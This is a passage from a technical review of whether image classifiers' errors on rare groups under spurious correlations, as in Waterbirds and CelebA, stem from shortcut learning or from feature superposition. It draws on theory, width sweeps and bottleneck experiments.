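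Models with very few random units also did poorly, because their units captured too little of the input. The worst-group error can therefore fall with width before it rises. A width sweep that stopped before the rise would show errors shrinking on data with a strong spurious correlation, which might be mistaken for evidence of superposition.

### Ordinary regression and very wide models

The argument so far depends on memorization and explains an increase in error under reweighting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli instead studied ordinary ERM for models that predict a number rather than a class. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one and calculated the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For a picture of a boat on blue water, this means keeping the water but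 replacing the boat with a truck. If the output still varies with the original label, the water must be influencing it.

They first considered linear regression with no regularization and more examples than input dimensions. If the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise, this method gives the spurious feature zero weight on average, because the core feature already explains everything in the label except the noise.

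Adding a *ridge penalty*, which charges for the sum of the squared weights, changes the answer. A small example shows why. Let the core and spurious features each be +1 or −1, with the label equal to the core feature, and let the two features have correlation $\rho$. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\tau$, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2}.$$

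Without a penalty on the squared weights, the weight on the spurious feature is zero. With a penalty, the spurious feature gets some weight, because sharing weight between two correlated features makes the sum of squares smaller. For example, a majority fraction of 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.9, and a penalty of 0.1 then gives weights of about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the spurious one. A waterbird on water would score about 0.95, while one in a forest would score about 0.5. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but noise would flip the second more easily.

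Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide random-features model behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even when nobody adds one. With $d$ core dimensions, $d$ spurious dimensions, $n$ examples, $p$ random units and an explicit penalty $\lambda$, the effective penalty is

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures how much of the units' activation function is linear, and $\tilde{\mu}$ measures how much is nonlinear. The left-hand term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so the model should still pick up the spurious correlation. In an experiment with 2,000 examples and $d = 400$, a model with tanh units picked up the correlation without any explicit penalty. A model with a nearly linear activation function, whose effective penalty was about a tenth as large, learned almost none of it.

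Only the right-hand term of the formula contains $p$, and that term shrinks as the model gets wider. Once a model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, adding more units should therefore barely change its reliance on the spurious feature. The theorem assumes that $p$ is much larger than $n$, so it doesn't describe what happens near the interpolation threshold.

Eliminating a model's reliance on a spurious feature can also increase its error on ordinary test data. For linear regression with enough data, Bombari and Mondelli showed that the regularization penalty with the lowest error on such data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. A researcher who tunes regularization on data with the original correlation may therefore select for reliance on the spurious feature.

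### Learning the shortcut first

Random-features models do not train the earlier layers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers learn through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples.

The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called XOR. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in the conflict examples, which make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data ($\lambda$ is not a penalty here). A network needs only a single weight to use this feature.

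At first, the parts of the weights that respond to the XOR rule and to the shortcut both grow at a rate proportional to their size. But the shortcut's correlation with the label adds a further term to its growth rate, about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the corresponding term for XOR. The shortcut therefore quickly dominates the network's output. The network then classifies nearly all majority examples correctly, so their loss becomes small and their influence on the weights fades. This slows the growth of the XOR part so much that it hardly develops.

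LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on conflict examples as $d$ grows. This happens even when the training set is large enough that the network would learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of conflict examples to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it covers only near-total correlations in high dimensions.

With a fixed share of conflict examples, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 input dimensions and a weaker correlation, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. They formed a separate group from the neurons that used the shortcut, which the network never fully forgot. A simplified calculation for a single neuron gives the growth rate of the XOR part, once the shortcut has settled, as

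$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.28 when 5% of examples are conflict examples and 0.014 when 0.1% are, so the core feature takes roughly 20 times as long to emerge in the second case. Error on conflict images may therefore depend on training time as well as network width.

The network in this analysis is trained on new examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorize. It can therefore come to rely mainly on a shortcut without the mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues proposed. The result holds over a broad range of widths but doesn't compare them, so it doesn't predict that wider networks do worse.

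Two other recent analyses also find a preference for shortcuts:

- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for learning the spurious feature faster early in training, $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$. Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If $\alpha$ is the majority fraction, a value of 0.95 means that the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature.
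- *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) breaks the output of a linear network into components and finds that those corresponding to shortcuts contribute most after training. They can still dominate when the analysis controls the margin, so the tendency towards minimum-norm solutions is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

### Models in which size helps the minority

Some theory instead predicts that larger models do better on small groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues studied random-features regression trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022). They concluded that overparameterization always improves predictions for the minority group.

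Maity and colleagues' data have a different structure, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The inputs of their two groups follow the same distribution, but the rule connecting inputs to outputs differs between the groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, the core feature follows the same rule in every group, and a model fails by using something else. Maity and colleagues' result is therefore closer to the case of a minority for which the majority's rule is wrong than to the case of a gull in front of an unusual background.

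Two simple models of the same data can also predict opposite effects of network size. Maity and colleagues first tried plain linear regression and found that overparameterization made minority predictions worse when the data had little noise. They considered this model inadequate because it disagreed with experiments on deep networks, since the theory alone couldn't show which of the two models resembled a real network.

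Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for each group's test error in a related model, a ridge regression on random projections of the input. In some settings, adding parameters does not remove the difference in error between groups. This undermines the idea that an error must be unusual if it persists in a wider model, though it is a weaker result than showing that the difference grows.

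### From these models to trained networks

This theory differs most from an image classifier in its fixed random layer. Extra width in a random-features model only adds random combinations of the same inputs, while in a trained network it can also change what the earlier layers learn. If a wider network learned to detect webbed feet more reliably, the core feature would become less noisy, and a classifier using it would have fewer images to memorize. The count above would then shift in favor of the core feature as width increased. Subramonian and colleagues caution similarly about their own model, citing a proof that random features often can't learn even a single ReLU neuron.

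The minimum-norm argument also describes the end point of training without regularization, which gradient descent approaches only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Real training stops earlier and usually includes some regularization. In the proof, each example has its own nearly independent noise vector, so memorizing one example has almost no effect on the others. Photographs have much more in common, so memorizing a photograph of a gull in a forest could change the scores of similar photographs.

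Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Their models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. Models trained on real images might rely on it because it is simpler, even if the core feature would be just as accurate. LaBonte and Muthukumar address that possibility, but only for two-layer networks and binary inputs with one core and one spurious feature, whereas a photograph of a bird contains many of both.

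## Width and size sweeps on image datasets with a known spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues also tested their prediction on photographs by training classifiers of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. Under reweighting, larger classifiers had higher worst-group error. Later experiments on the same datasets found that worst-group error stayed flat or fell as models grew. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in training objective, starting weights and which part of the model they enlarged.

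### Reweighted training

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-10, a small convolutional network, on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96, apparently starting from random weights. If width is the number of channels in the first of the network's four stages, and that number doubles at each later stage as in a standard ResNet-18, the last stage has 8 channels in the narrowest network and 768 in the widest. Reweighting made each photograph of a blond man count about 52 times as much as one of a non-blond woman.

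The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though the average test error improved. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a 25% error rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but the rise of more than 34 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

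If all these networks represented the same features, the mean squared interference should have fallen by a factor of almost 100 between the narrowest and the widest. But the error more than doubled, so something else outweighed any benefit from reduced interference. The narrowest network may still have been crowded. With so few channels, it probably left out many features, and reweighting strongly favored keeping hair color.

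For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues instead passed each image through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed. They fed its output into the same kind of random-features model as in their simulations, with 1 to 10,000 random units. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 units, which still misclassified 17.7% of the training images in its worst group. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

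Every model in this sweep received the same ResNet-18 activations, so any superposition in the ResNet-18 was the same at 90 units as at 10,000. The sweep therefore can't show whether reducing that superposition would reduce the errors. It shows only how a larger classifier uses a fixed set of features. The smallest models had the lowest worst-group error, even though they may have crowded the features further by compressing the 512 channels of the ResNet-18's last stage into 90 random units.

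On both datasets, the large models did worst on the smallest group, blond men or waterbirds on land, although they classified every training image in that group correctly. The memorization argument predicts this pattern.

The direction of the effect also depended on regularization. The CelebA networks had a weak penalty on large weights ($10^{-4}$) and the Waterbirds classifiers had practically none. Raising the penalty to 0.1 prevented the large models from fitting all the training data and lowered their worst-group error on both datasets. A small network was still the best on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the curve seemed to reverse, with error falling as size increased over the range tested, even though the images, frozen network and reweighting were unchanged.

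### Removing the correlation instead of reweighting it

*Subsampling* also gives the four groups equal influence. It randomly discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one. This leaves 56 images per group in Waterbirds and 1,387 per group in CelebA, which together make up less than 5% of either training set. Sagawa and colleagues then trained with ordinary ERM on the remaining images.

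With subsampling, larger models had lower error both on average and on the worst group, on both datasets. On CelebA:

| Model and training | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighted full data | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Overparameterized network, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Unlike reweighting, subsampling changes what a large network has to memorize. On the full Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background has to memorize 5% of the images. After subsampling, it has to memorize 112 of the 224 remaining images, so using the background no longer reduces the amount of memorization needed.

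This comparison is good evidence that a shortage of channels did not cause most of the large CelebA networks' errors. Overparameterized ResNet-10s misclassified more than 60% of blond men with reweighting, but an overparameterized ResNet-10 had an error of at most 15.1% on the same group with subsampling. Networks of this kind therefore have enough channels to recognize blond hair on men. The reweighted networks trained on 162,770 photographs and the subsampled one on 5,548, so the reweighted networks may represent more features and be more crowded at the same width. To explain the difference, however, that crowding would have to raise the error on blond men by about 45 points without making the network worse on average.

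The falling curve under subsampling is harder to interpret. Gender no longer predicts hair color in the subsampled data, so the errors that disappear as the network grows are unlikely to come from that correlation. They could come from interference, but a wider network might also learn a better hair-color feature.

### Ordinary training

Reweighting and subsampling both require labels for the spurious feature in every training image. Without them, the usual choice is ERM on the full dataset. Sagawa and colleagues also ran their sweeps with ERM, and the worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The average error fell to 4.6% and 4.2%, respectively, and was lowest in very large models.

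In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ERM across many more networks. They varied depth and width separately and compared training from random weights with *finetuning*, which starts from a network *pretrained* on another dataset, here ImageNet. Besides Waterbirds and the CelebA hair task, they used a second CelebA task, in which the label is lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. They trained every network until it fitted nearly all its training data and used the same hyperparameters at every size within a series.

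For networks trained from random weights, neither width nor depth had much effect on worst-group error on any of the three tasks. For pretrained networks, size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks, but worst-group error on Waterbirds fell steadily as the networks grew. Pham and colleagues report an improvement of about 18.39% from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152, but don't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points.

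That comparison changes depth as well as width. A ResNet-152 is far deeper than a ResNet-18, and its last stage has 2,048 channels instead of 512. Two other series give cleaner evidence about width. One compares a standard ResNet-18 with three narrower versions, which seem from their names to have a quarter, half and three quarters of its width. The other compares MobileNets, compact networks designed for small devices, at several widths. In both series, the wider pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds.

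This result looks most like relief from superposition. Quadrupling the width should cut mean squared interference to about a quarter if the features stay the same. But the wider networks were also wider during pretraining, which may have given them better features for recognizing birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. The flat curves for networks trained from scratch fit this explanation well, since extra width did not help when networks had to learn about birds from 4,795 images with a strong background correlation. If width helped mainly by giving the same features more room, we would expect at least some improvement there too, unless those networks were below the critical width or relied so heavily on the background that a clearer bird feature made no difference.

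Pham and colleagues also used ERM to repeat the two sweeps by Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error fell as they added random features, then stayed near 50% beyond 1,000 features. On the CelebA hair task, it fell slightly and levelled off at a similar value. Both teams therefore found that, under ERM, the larger models do poorly on conflict images and that increasing their size further doesn't make them clearly worse.

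Changing the objective had a much larger effect than changing the size. Pham and colleagues compared their ERM results with earlier results for *group DRO*, which uses group labels to minimize the loss on the group currently doing worst. Worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with ERM and 84.6% with group DRO on Waterbirds, and 58.4% with ERM and 88.3% with group DRO on CelebA. These gaps are approximate because the group DRO figures come from separate experiments with different settings. But group DRO adds no dimensions, so gaps this large suggest that many ERM errors on conflict images come from how the network uses its features.

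ERM still has this weakness in recent work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that ERM classifiers had consistently poor accuracy on minority groups ("Clever Hans" behavior is another term for reliance on shortcuts). When the spurious feature was very simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on CelebA photographs, the models relied on it almost exclusively. These experiments varied the data and the spurious feature rather than the size of the network, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier sweeps' results.

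### Balancing the labels

Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, in addition to its imbalance in backgrounds. A classifier that is unsure about a bird can lower its average loss by favoring "landbird". It may therefore misclassify a gull in a forest even if it ignores backgrounds, and is more likely to if it uses them. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond photographs as blond ones, which adds to the errors on blond men in the same way.

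In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied how the effect of model size changes when the labels are balanced. They finetuned ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, in six sizes from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. They trained the networks to completion instead of stopping early, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

*Class balancing* needs only the labels, not the groups. LaBonte and colleagues compared several versions:

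- *Subsetting* discards images from the larger class until the two classes are equal in size.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the images but draws the smaller class more often during training.
- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio between the class sizes.
- *Mixture balancing*, their own proposal, discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

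With a suitable method, larger ConvNeXt networks had higher worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, and accuracy kept improving well past the interpolation threshold. Across the image and text datasets, the gains reached 12% among models that fitted all their training data and 40% among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, although the worst declines were on a dataset of online comments rather than on images. Swin Transformers, vision models with a different architecture, behaved similarly.

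Class balancing doesn't weaken the background correlation in Waterbirds, because discarding landbirds at random leaves the majority fraction at about 0.95. If the benefit of size depends on balancing the labels, part of the worst-group error in an unbalanced sweep comes from a preference for the common label. A researcher who doesn't account for that preference in a width sweep could easily mistake its effects for those of superposition or reliance on the background.

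The choice of balancing method also mattered, for reasons that depend on the groups:

- Subsetting hurt on Waterbirds. The number of landbirds on water drops from 184 to about 56, leaving the network with very few examples of that group.
- Subsetting helped on CelebA. It removes only non-blond photographs, so all 1,387 blond men remain and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.
- Upsampling and upweighting on CelebA worked early in training, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the blond men, whom they saw or counted much more often.

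The collapse resembles what Sagawa and colleagues found under reweighting, but here the network's size stayed the same and only the training time increased. Either widening a network or training it for longer can let it memorize the conflict images, so two sweeps over the same widths could disagree just because one stopped training earlier.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet comparison, this time balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, larger networks now helped much more, whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets were still no better than smaller ones. ConvNeXt networks improved with size on CelebA, so the trend depends on the model family even with the same data and balanced classes.

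Few of these comparisons isolate width. ConvNeXt networks mostly get deeper as they get wider. Only the three smallest differ in width alone, with 40, 48 and 64 channels in their first stage, and going from 40 to 64 should reduce mean squared interference by less than 40% in the simplest case. Only the two largest Swin Transformers have the same depth but different widths, 96 and 128 channels. The rest of the evidence is about model size in general.

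### Features or final classifier

Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, asked whether an overparameterized network's errors on rare groups come from its features or from its final layer. They left the features alone and changed only the last step, in two ways:

1. **Retraining the classifier.** They trained a network with ERM, froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer, for instance on data with fewer images from the dominant groups.
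2. **Moving the threshold.** They kept the trained classifier but changed the score at which it switches from one label to the other, using a different threshold for each value of the spurious feature. This requires knowing the spurious feature of every test image.

Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the whole training process. After correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Menon and colleagues concluded that in some settings the bias of an overparameterized network can be confined to its classification layer.

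This supports the shortcut explanation, since a new linear classifier can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. It doesn't rule out overlapping feature directions, though. Suppose the directions for webbed feet and forest have length 1 and a dot product of −0.6, as in the earlier example. Reading along $w_{\text{feet}}$ picks up −0.6 from the forest. But the readout

$$v = \frac{w_{\text{feet}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{forest}}}{0.64}$$

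gives exactly 1 for the feet and 0 for the forest. Its cost is that random interference from all the other features grows by 25%, because $v$ has length 1.25. Retraining the last layer on balanced data could find a readout like this one. The error would disappear without any change in width, even though overlap had contributed to it. Retraining would fail if the two features shared a single dimension, as in the smallest toy example, because both would then cancel before reaching the last layer.

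Menon and colleagues also found that the classifier's scores differed between groups by a consistent shift, which is why moving the threshold works. This counts against interference from many random features, which would raise the score in some images and lower it in others. A shortcut would produce a consistent shift, because the forest lowers the "waterbird" score by a similar amount in every picture. A single strong overlap between "forest" and "webbed feet" would also produce a consistent shift.

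LaBonte and colleagues took the activations just before the final layer of one small ConvNeXt network and measured how much each group's activations varied along their most variable direction. Within each class, the smaller group's activations nearly always varied at least as much as the larger group's. The only exception was one of three runs for non-blond hair, where the two groups are almost equal in size. So the features may not be equally good for all groups, even when the final layer causes much of the error. Interference could make the activations of conflict images more variable, but so could having few such images to learn from. They measured only one network size, so we can't tell whether the difference shrinks with width.

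### Why the directions differ

| Sweep | Dataset | Objective | Starting weights | What grew | Worst-group error with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | CelebA | Group reweighting | Apparently random | ResNet-10 width | Rises |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | Group reweighting | Pretrained, frozen | Random units after a ResNet-18 | Lowest at 90 units, then higher |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Both | ERM | As above | As above | High throughout |
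| Sagawa and colleagues | Both | ERM on subsampled groups | As above | As above | Falls |
| Pham and colleagues | Both | ERM | Random | Width or depth | Flat |
| Pham and colleagues | Waterbirds | ERM | Pretrained | Width or depth | Falls |
| Pham and colleagues | CelebA | ERM | Pretrained | Width or depth | Flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Both | Class-balanced ERM | Pretrained | ConvNeXt width and depth | Falls |
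| LaBonte and colleagues | CelebA | Class-balanced ERM | Pretrained | ResNet depth and width | Flat |

On CelebA, worst-group error rises with network size under reweighting but stays flat under ERM. The difference is mainly in the small networks, which do much better with reweighting than with ERM, as in the simulations. Large networks have a worst-group error of at least about 50% with either method. With ERM, small networks already have high error, so it can't rise much with size. LaBonte and colleagues describe the harm from width that Sagawa and colleagues found earlier as a result of class-imbalanced ERM, but Sagawa and colleagues found it under group reweighting.

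Pretraining probably explains most of the difference between the flat and falling curves on Waterbirds. A pretrained network has learned many of its features before it sees the correlation between birds and backgrounds, and a larger one may have learned better bird features. ImageNet includes many kinds of birds but isn't a face dataset, which may be why pretrained ResNets improved with size on Waterbirds and not on CelebA. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

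Someone applying the simple width test to this table would attribute errors on waterbirds in forests to the spurious correlation if the network started from random weights, and to superposition if it started from ImageNet weights, even though the training images are the same. The two kinds of network may fail for different reasons, but the error curves can't establish that, because none of these sweeps measured how much the feature directions overlapped at each width.

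## Experiments that change the room for features in image classifiers

More recent experiments did measure overlap, though only at the output. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) inserted a narrow layer just before the outputs of several image classifiers, varied its width, and measured how much the directions for different classes overlapped at each width. Widening the layer reduced the overlap by nearly the same amount in every kind of network, but its effect on ordinary errors ranged from very large to none.

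### A bottleneck before the class scores

In these networks, a linear layer compresses the output of the earlier layers into $m$ numbers, $h$, and another linear layer turns $h$ into scores for $k$ classes. The score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$, so $w_c$ is the direction in $h$ that counts as evidence for that class. These directions are rows of the network's weights, so they don't have to be estimated with an SAE. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap as the average absolute cosine between pairs of them, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions on the same line.

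They trained a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer from random weights, with five runs at each width. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses simpler layers. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | $m$ | Overlap | Transformer accuracy | MLP-Mixer accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
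|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.60–0.61 | 58.7% | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.43–0.47 | 79.0% | 89.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.22–0.26 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.16 | 66.3% | 66.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.12 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.08 | 67.9% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.04–0.06 | 70.2% | 68.1% | 83.2% |

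The overlaps on CIFAR-10 are close to what geometry alone would give. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle are 36° apart. Each has an absolute cosine of 0.81 with four of the others, 0.31 with another four, and 1 with the opposite one. The average is 0.61, the same as the networks' average at $m = 2$.

In ten dimensions, ten directions could all be at right angles, so an overlap of 0.12 may look like mild crowding. But a classifier has no reason to arrange its class directions that way. Adding the same vector to all ten directions changes every score equally and leaves the predicted label unchanged, while weight decay removes any such shared part. The directions therefore tend to add up to zero. If ten directions of length 1 add up to zero, then

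$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c w_c\Big\|^2 = 10 + 90 \times (\text{average cosine}),$$

so the average cosine is −1/9, and the average absolute cosine can't be below 0.11. An overlap of 0.12 is therefore almost as low as a ten-class head can go and isn't evidence of crowding.

For the same reason, this measure is of limited use on Waterbirds. The dataset has only two classes, so the directions for "waterbird" and "landbird" are opposite at any width, and their overlap is always 1. Detecting crowding would require the directions of features such as webbed feet and forest, which aren't rows of the output layer.

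### The same overlap with very different errors

With a bottleneck of two units ($m = 2$), the three networks have nearly the same overlap between class directions on CIFAR-10, but the transformer misclassifies 41.3% of the test images and the ResNet-50 only 5.5%. Widening the bottleneck to ten units cuts the transformer's error by about 31 percentage points and the ResNet-50's by less than 3. Overlap alone is therefore not enough to cause many ordinary errors.

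A network can separate ten classes with two numbers. Suppose the class directions have the same length and are evenly spaced around a circle, 36° apart. The correct class gets the highest score whenever the activation points within 18° of its direction, so a network that does this for every image makes no mistakes. This is true even though the next class scores 81% as high when the activation points exactly in the correct direction. With ten evenly spread directions in ten dimensions, the angle between any two is about 96°, and the 18° limit rises to about 48°. Widening the bottleneck therefore makes the output layer more tolerant of imprecise activations, which helps only if the earlier layers produce them.

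Results from two other settings fit this picture:

- **Less training data.** STL-10 has ten classes but only 5,000 labeled training images. Stevinson and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for it because their transformer needed more data. Its accuracy rose from 67.1% at $m = 2$ to 89.0% at $m = 10$, while overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12. The ResNet-50's tolerance of a narrow bottleneck on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't come from its architecture alone.
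- **Pretraining.** They also took a larger transformer pretrained on about 15 million images, finetuned it on CIFAR-10 and gave it the same kind of bottleneck. Its accuracy was close to 100%.

These comparisons make the width test harder to interpret, even when the error falls steeply. Widening the bottleneck removes most of the transformer's extra errors at $m = 2$, but better features from the earlier layers would probably remove many of them too. Those errors occur only when the output layer is crowded and the activations are imprecise, so crowding alone doesn't explain them.

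The ResNet-50 results don't show that overlap is harmless, either. The error rate is 5.5% at $m = 2$, about twice the 2.8% at $m = 10$, although most of the improvement comes between $m = 2$ and $m = 3$. CIFAR-100 gives a clearer negative result, because the ResNet-50's overlap falls by about two thirds but its error stays at about 17%. Its class directions apparently overlap too weakly at $m = 20$ to affect the label, as in the earlier calculation where a layer has superposition but makes almost no readout errors.

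The number of classes per dimension is a poor predictor of whether a bottleneck will reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have five classes per dimension at their narrowest setting, but the transformer loses about 31 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in 2 dimensions, and only 4 on CIFAR-100, in 20 dimensions. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it loses 3.3 points when the bottleneck is narrowed from 200 units to 40. Directions have much more room to spread out in 20 or 40 dimensions than in 2.

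A bottleneck at the output also tests only part of the superposition hypothesis. It leaves the width of the earlier layers unchanged, so the transformer's remaining 10.7% error on CIFAR-10 could still involve crowding in those layers. Each test image also has a single label and so may provide strong evidence for only one or two classes, whereas in the theory above, interference comes from many features being active together, such as the contents of a forest scene.

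### Which classes overlap

Every network with a two-unit bottleneck has to place some classes close together, but those classes could differ between runs. Stevinson and colleagues checked this by correlating the tables of overlaps from different runs. For the four datasets in their main comparison, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. "Cat" tended to lie near "dog", which suggests that visual similarity determines much of the arrangement.

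Experiments on artificial data support the idea that the data shape the overlaps. In a small network with six classes and two dimensions, the arrangements from different runs had an average correlation of 0.18 when evidence for each class occurred independently. When the classes formed a ring and neighbors tended to occur together, the correlation was 0.92. Class directions in trained networks are therefore unlike the random directions in the earlier calculations. If their overlaps cause errors, the same confusions should recur across runs, so consistent errors could come from interference as well as from a shortcut.

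A correlation between overlap and confusion wouldn't show which one causes the other. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that classes end up close together because the network struggles to tell them apart. In the pretrained transformer, which made hardly any mistakes, the classes were about evenly spaced and their order varied at random between runs. The directions for cats and dogs may overlap because the network confuses the animals, not the other way around.

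### Deliberate attacks and accidental damage

Stevinson and colleagues mainly wanted to explain adversarial examples. Their attack on the image classifiers changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, in the results below, to increase the network's loss. The attack's side effects on other classes followed the overlaps between class directions. For example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as expected from the angles between those directions. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 at $m = 2$ and 0.16 at $m = 10$.

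A high correlation is unsurprising at $m = 2$. All ten scores then depend on the same two numbers, so moving an activation from "truck" towards "car" has to change the other scores in nearly fixed proportions. The correlation shows how an attack changes the scores, but it doesn't show that overlap makes the attack easier. Accuracy under attack is more informative about that. The same experiment included CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of accidental damage, such as blur, noise and simulated weather:

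| $m$ | Unaltered images | Damaged images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on attacked images is low at every width and barely rises with width, even though accuracy on damaged images improves. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The result also counts against overlap in the output layer as the main cause, because reducing the overlap almost to its minimum made the transformer only slightly harder to attack. But crowding had a strong effect in their artificial networks, where accuracy under attack with two hidden dimensions fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they expect other causes to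 matter more in some networks.

The results for damaged images are more relevant to natural errors. Accuracy on them is between 85% and 87% of the accuracy on unaltered images at every width. If overlap made the class scores fragile, damage should reduce the narrowest network's accuracy by a larger proportion, but it doesn't. This is only moderate evidence, because the 57.6% of images that the narrowest network classifies correctly are probably the easier ones, which should also be easier to recognize when blurred.

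### Less room at the same width

Stevinson and colleagues also trained the transformer on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, to test whether a low effective dimension has the same effect as one. They kept the layer before the output at 384 units and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. They estimated the effective dimension as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations.

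| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 with no change in width, and attacks had side effects much like those in networks with a bottleneck. Conversely, a width sweep could change the width without changing the effective dimension. If the activations occupied about 29 dimensions in both a 384-unit layer and a 768-unit one, doubling the width would give the features little extra room. A flat error curve would then not show how errors change when features are less crowded.

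The number of labels may also limit how many dimensions the final layer uses. Ten class directions that add up to zero span only nine dimensions, and once a network classifies its training images correctly, it gains little from variation outside those nine. Waterbirds has two labels, so its class directions span only one dimension. The final layer of a network trained for a long time on two labels might therefore have a very low effective dimension at every width, and any effect of width would then have to come from earlier layers.

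Effective dimension is an imperfect measure of room. A rare feature such as "webbed feet on a bird in a forest" contributes little to the total variance, so its direction could lie outside the 29 dimensions that account for 95% of that variance. Weight decay can also make a network drop features, as it did in the toy models of Liu and colleagues, so a lower effective dimension needn't mean the same features are more crowded. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary errors, because it compares the side effects of attacks and not accuracy on unaltered images.

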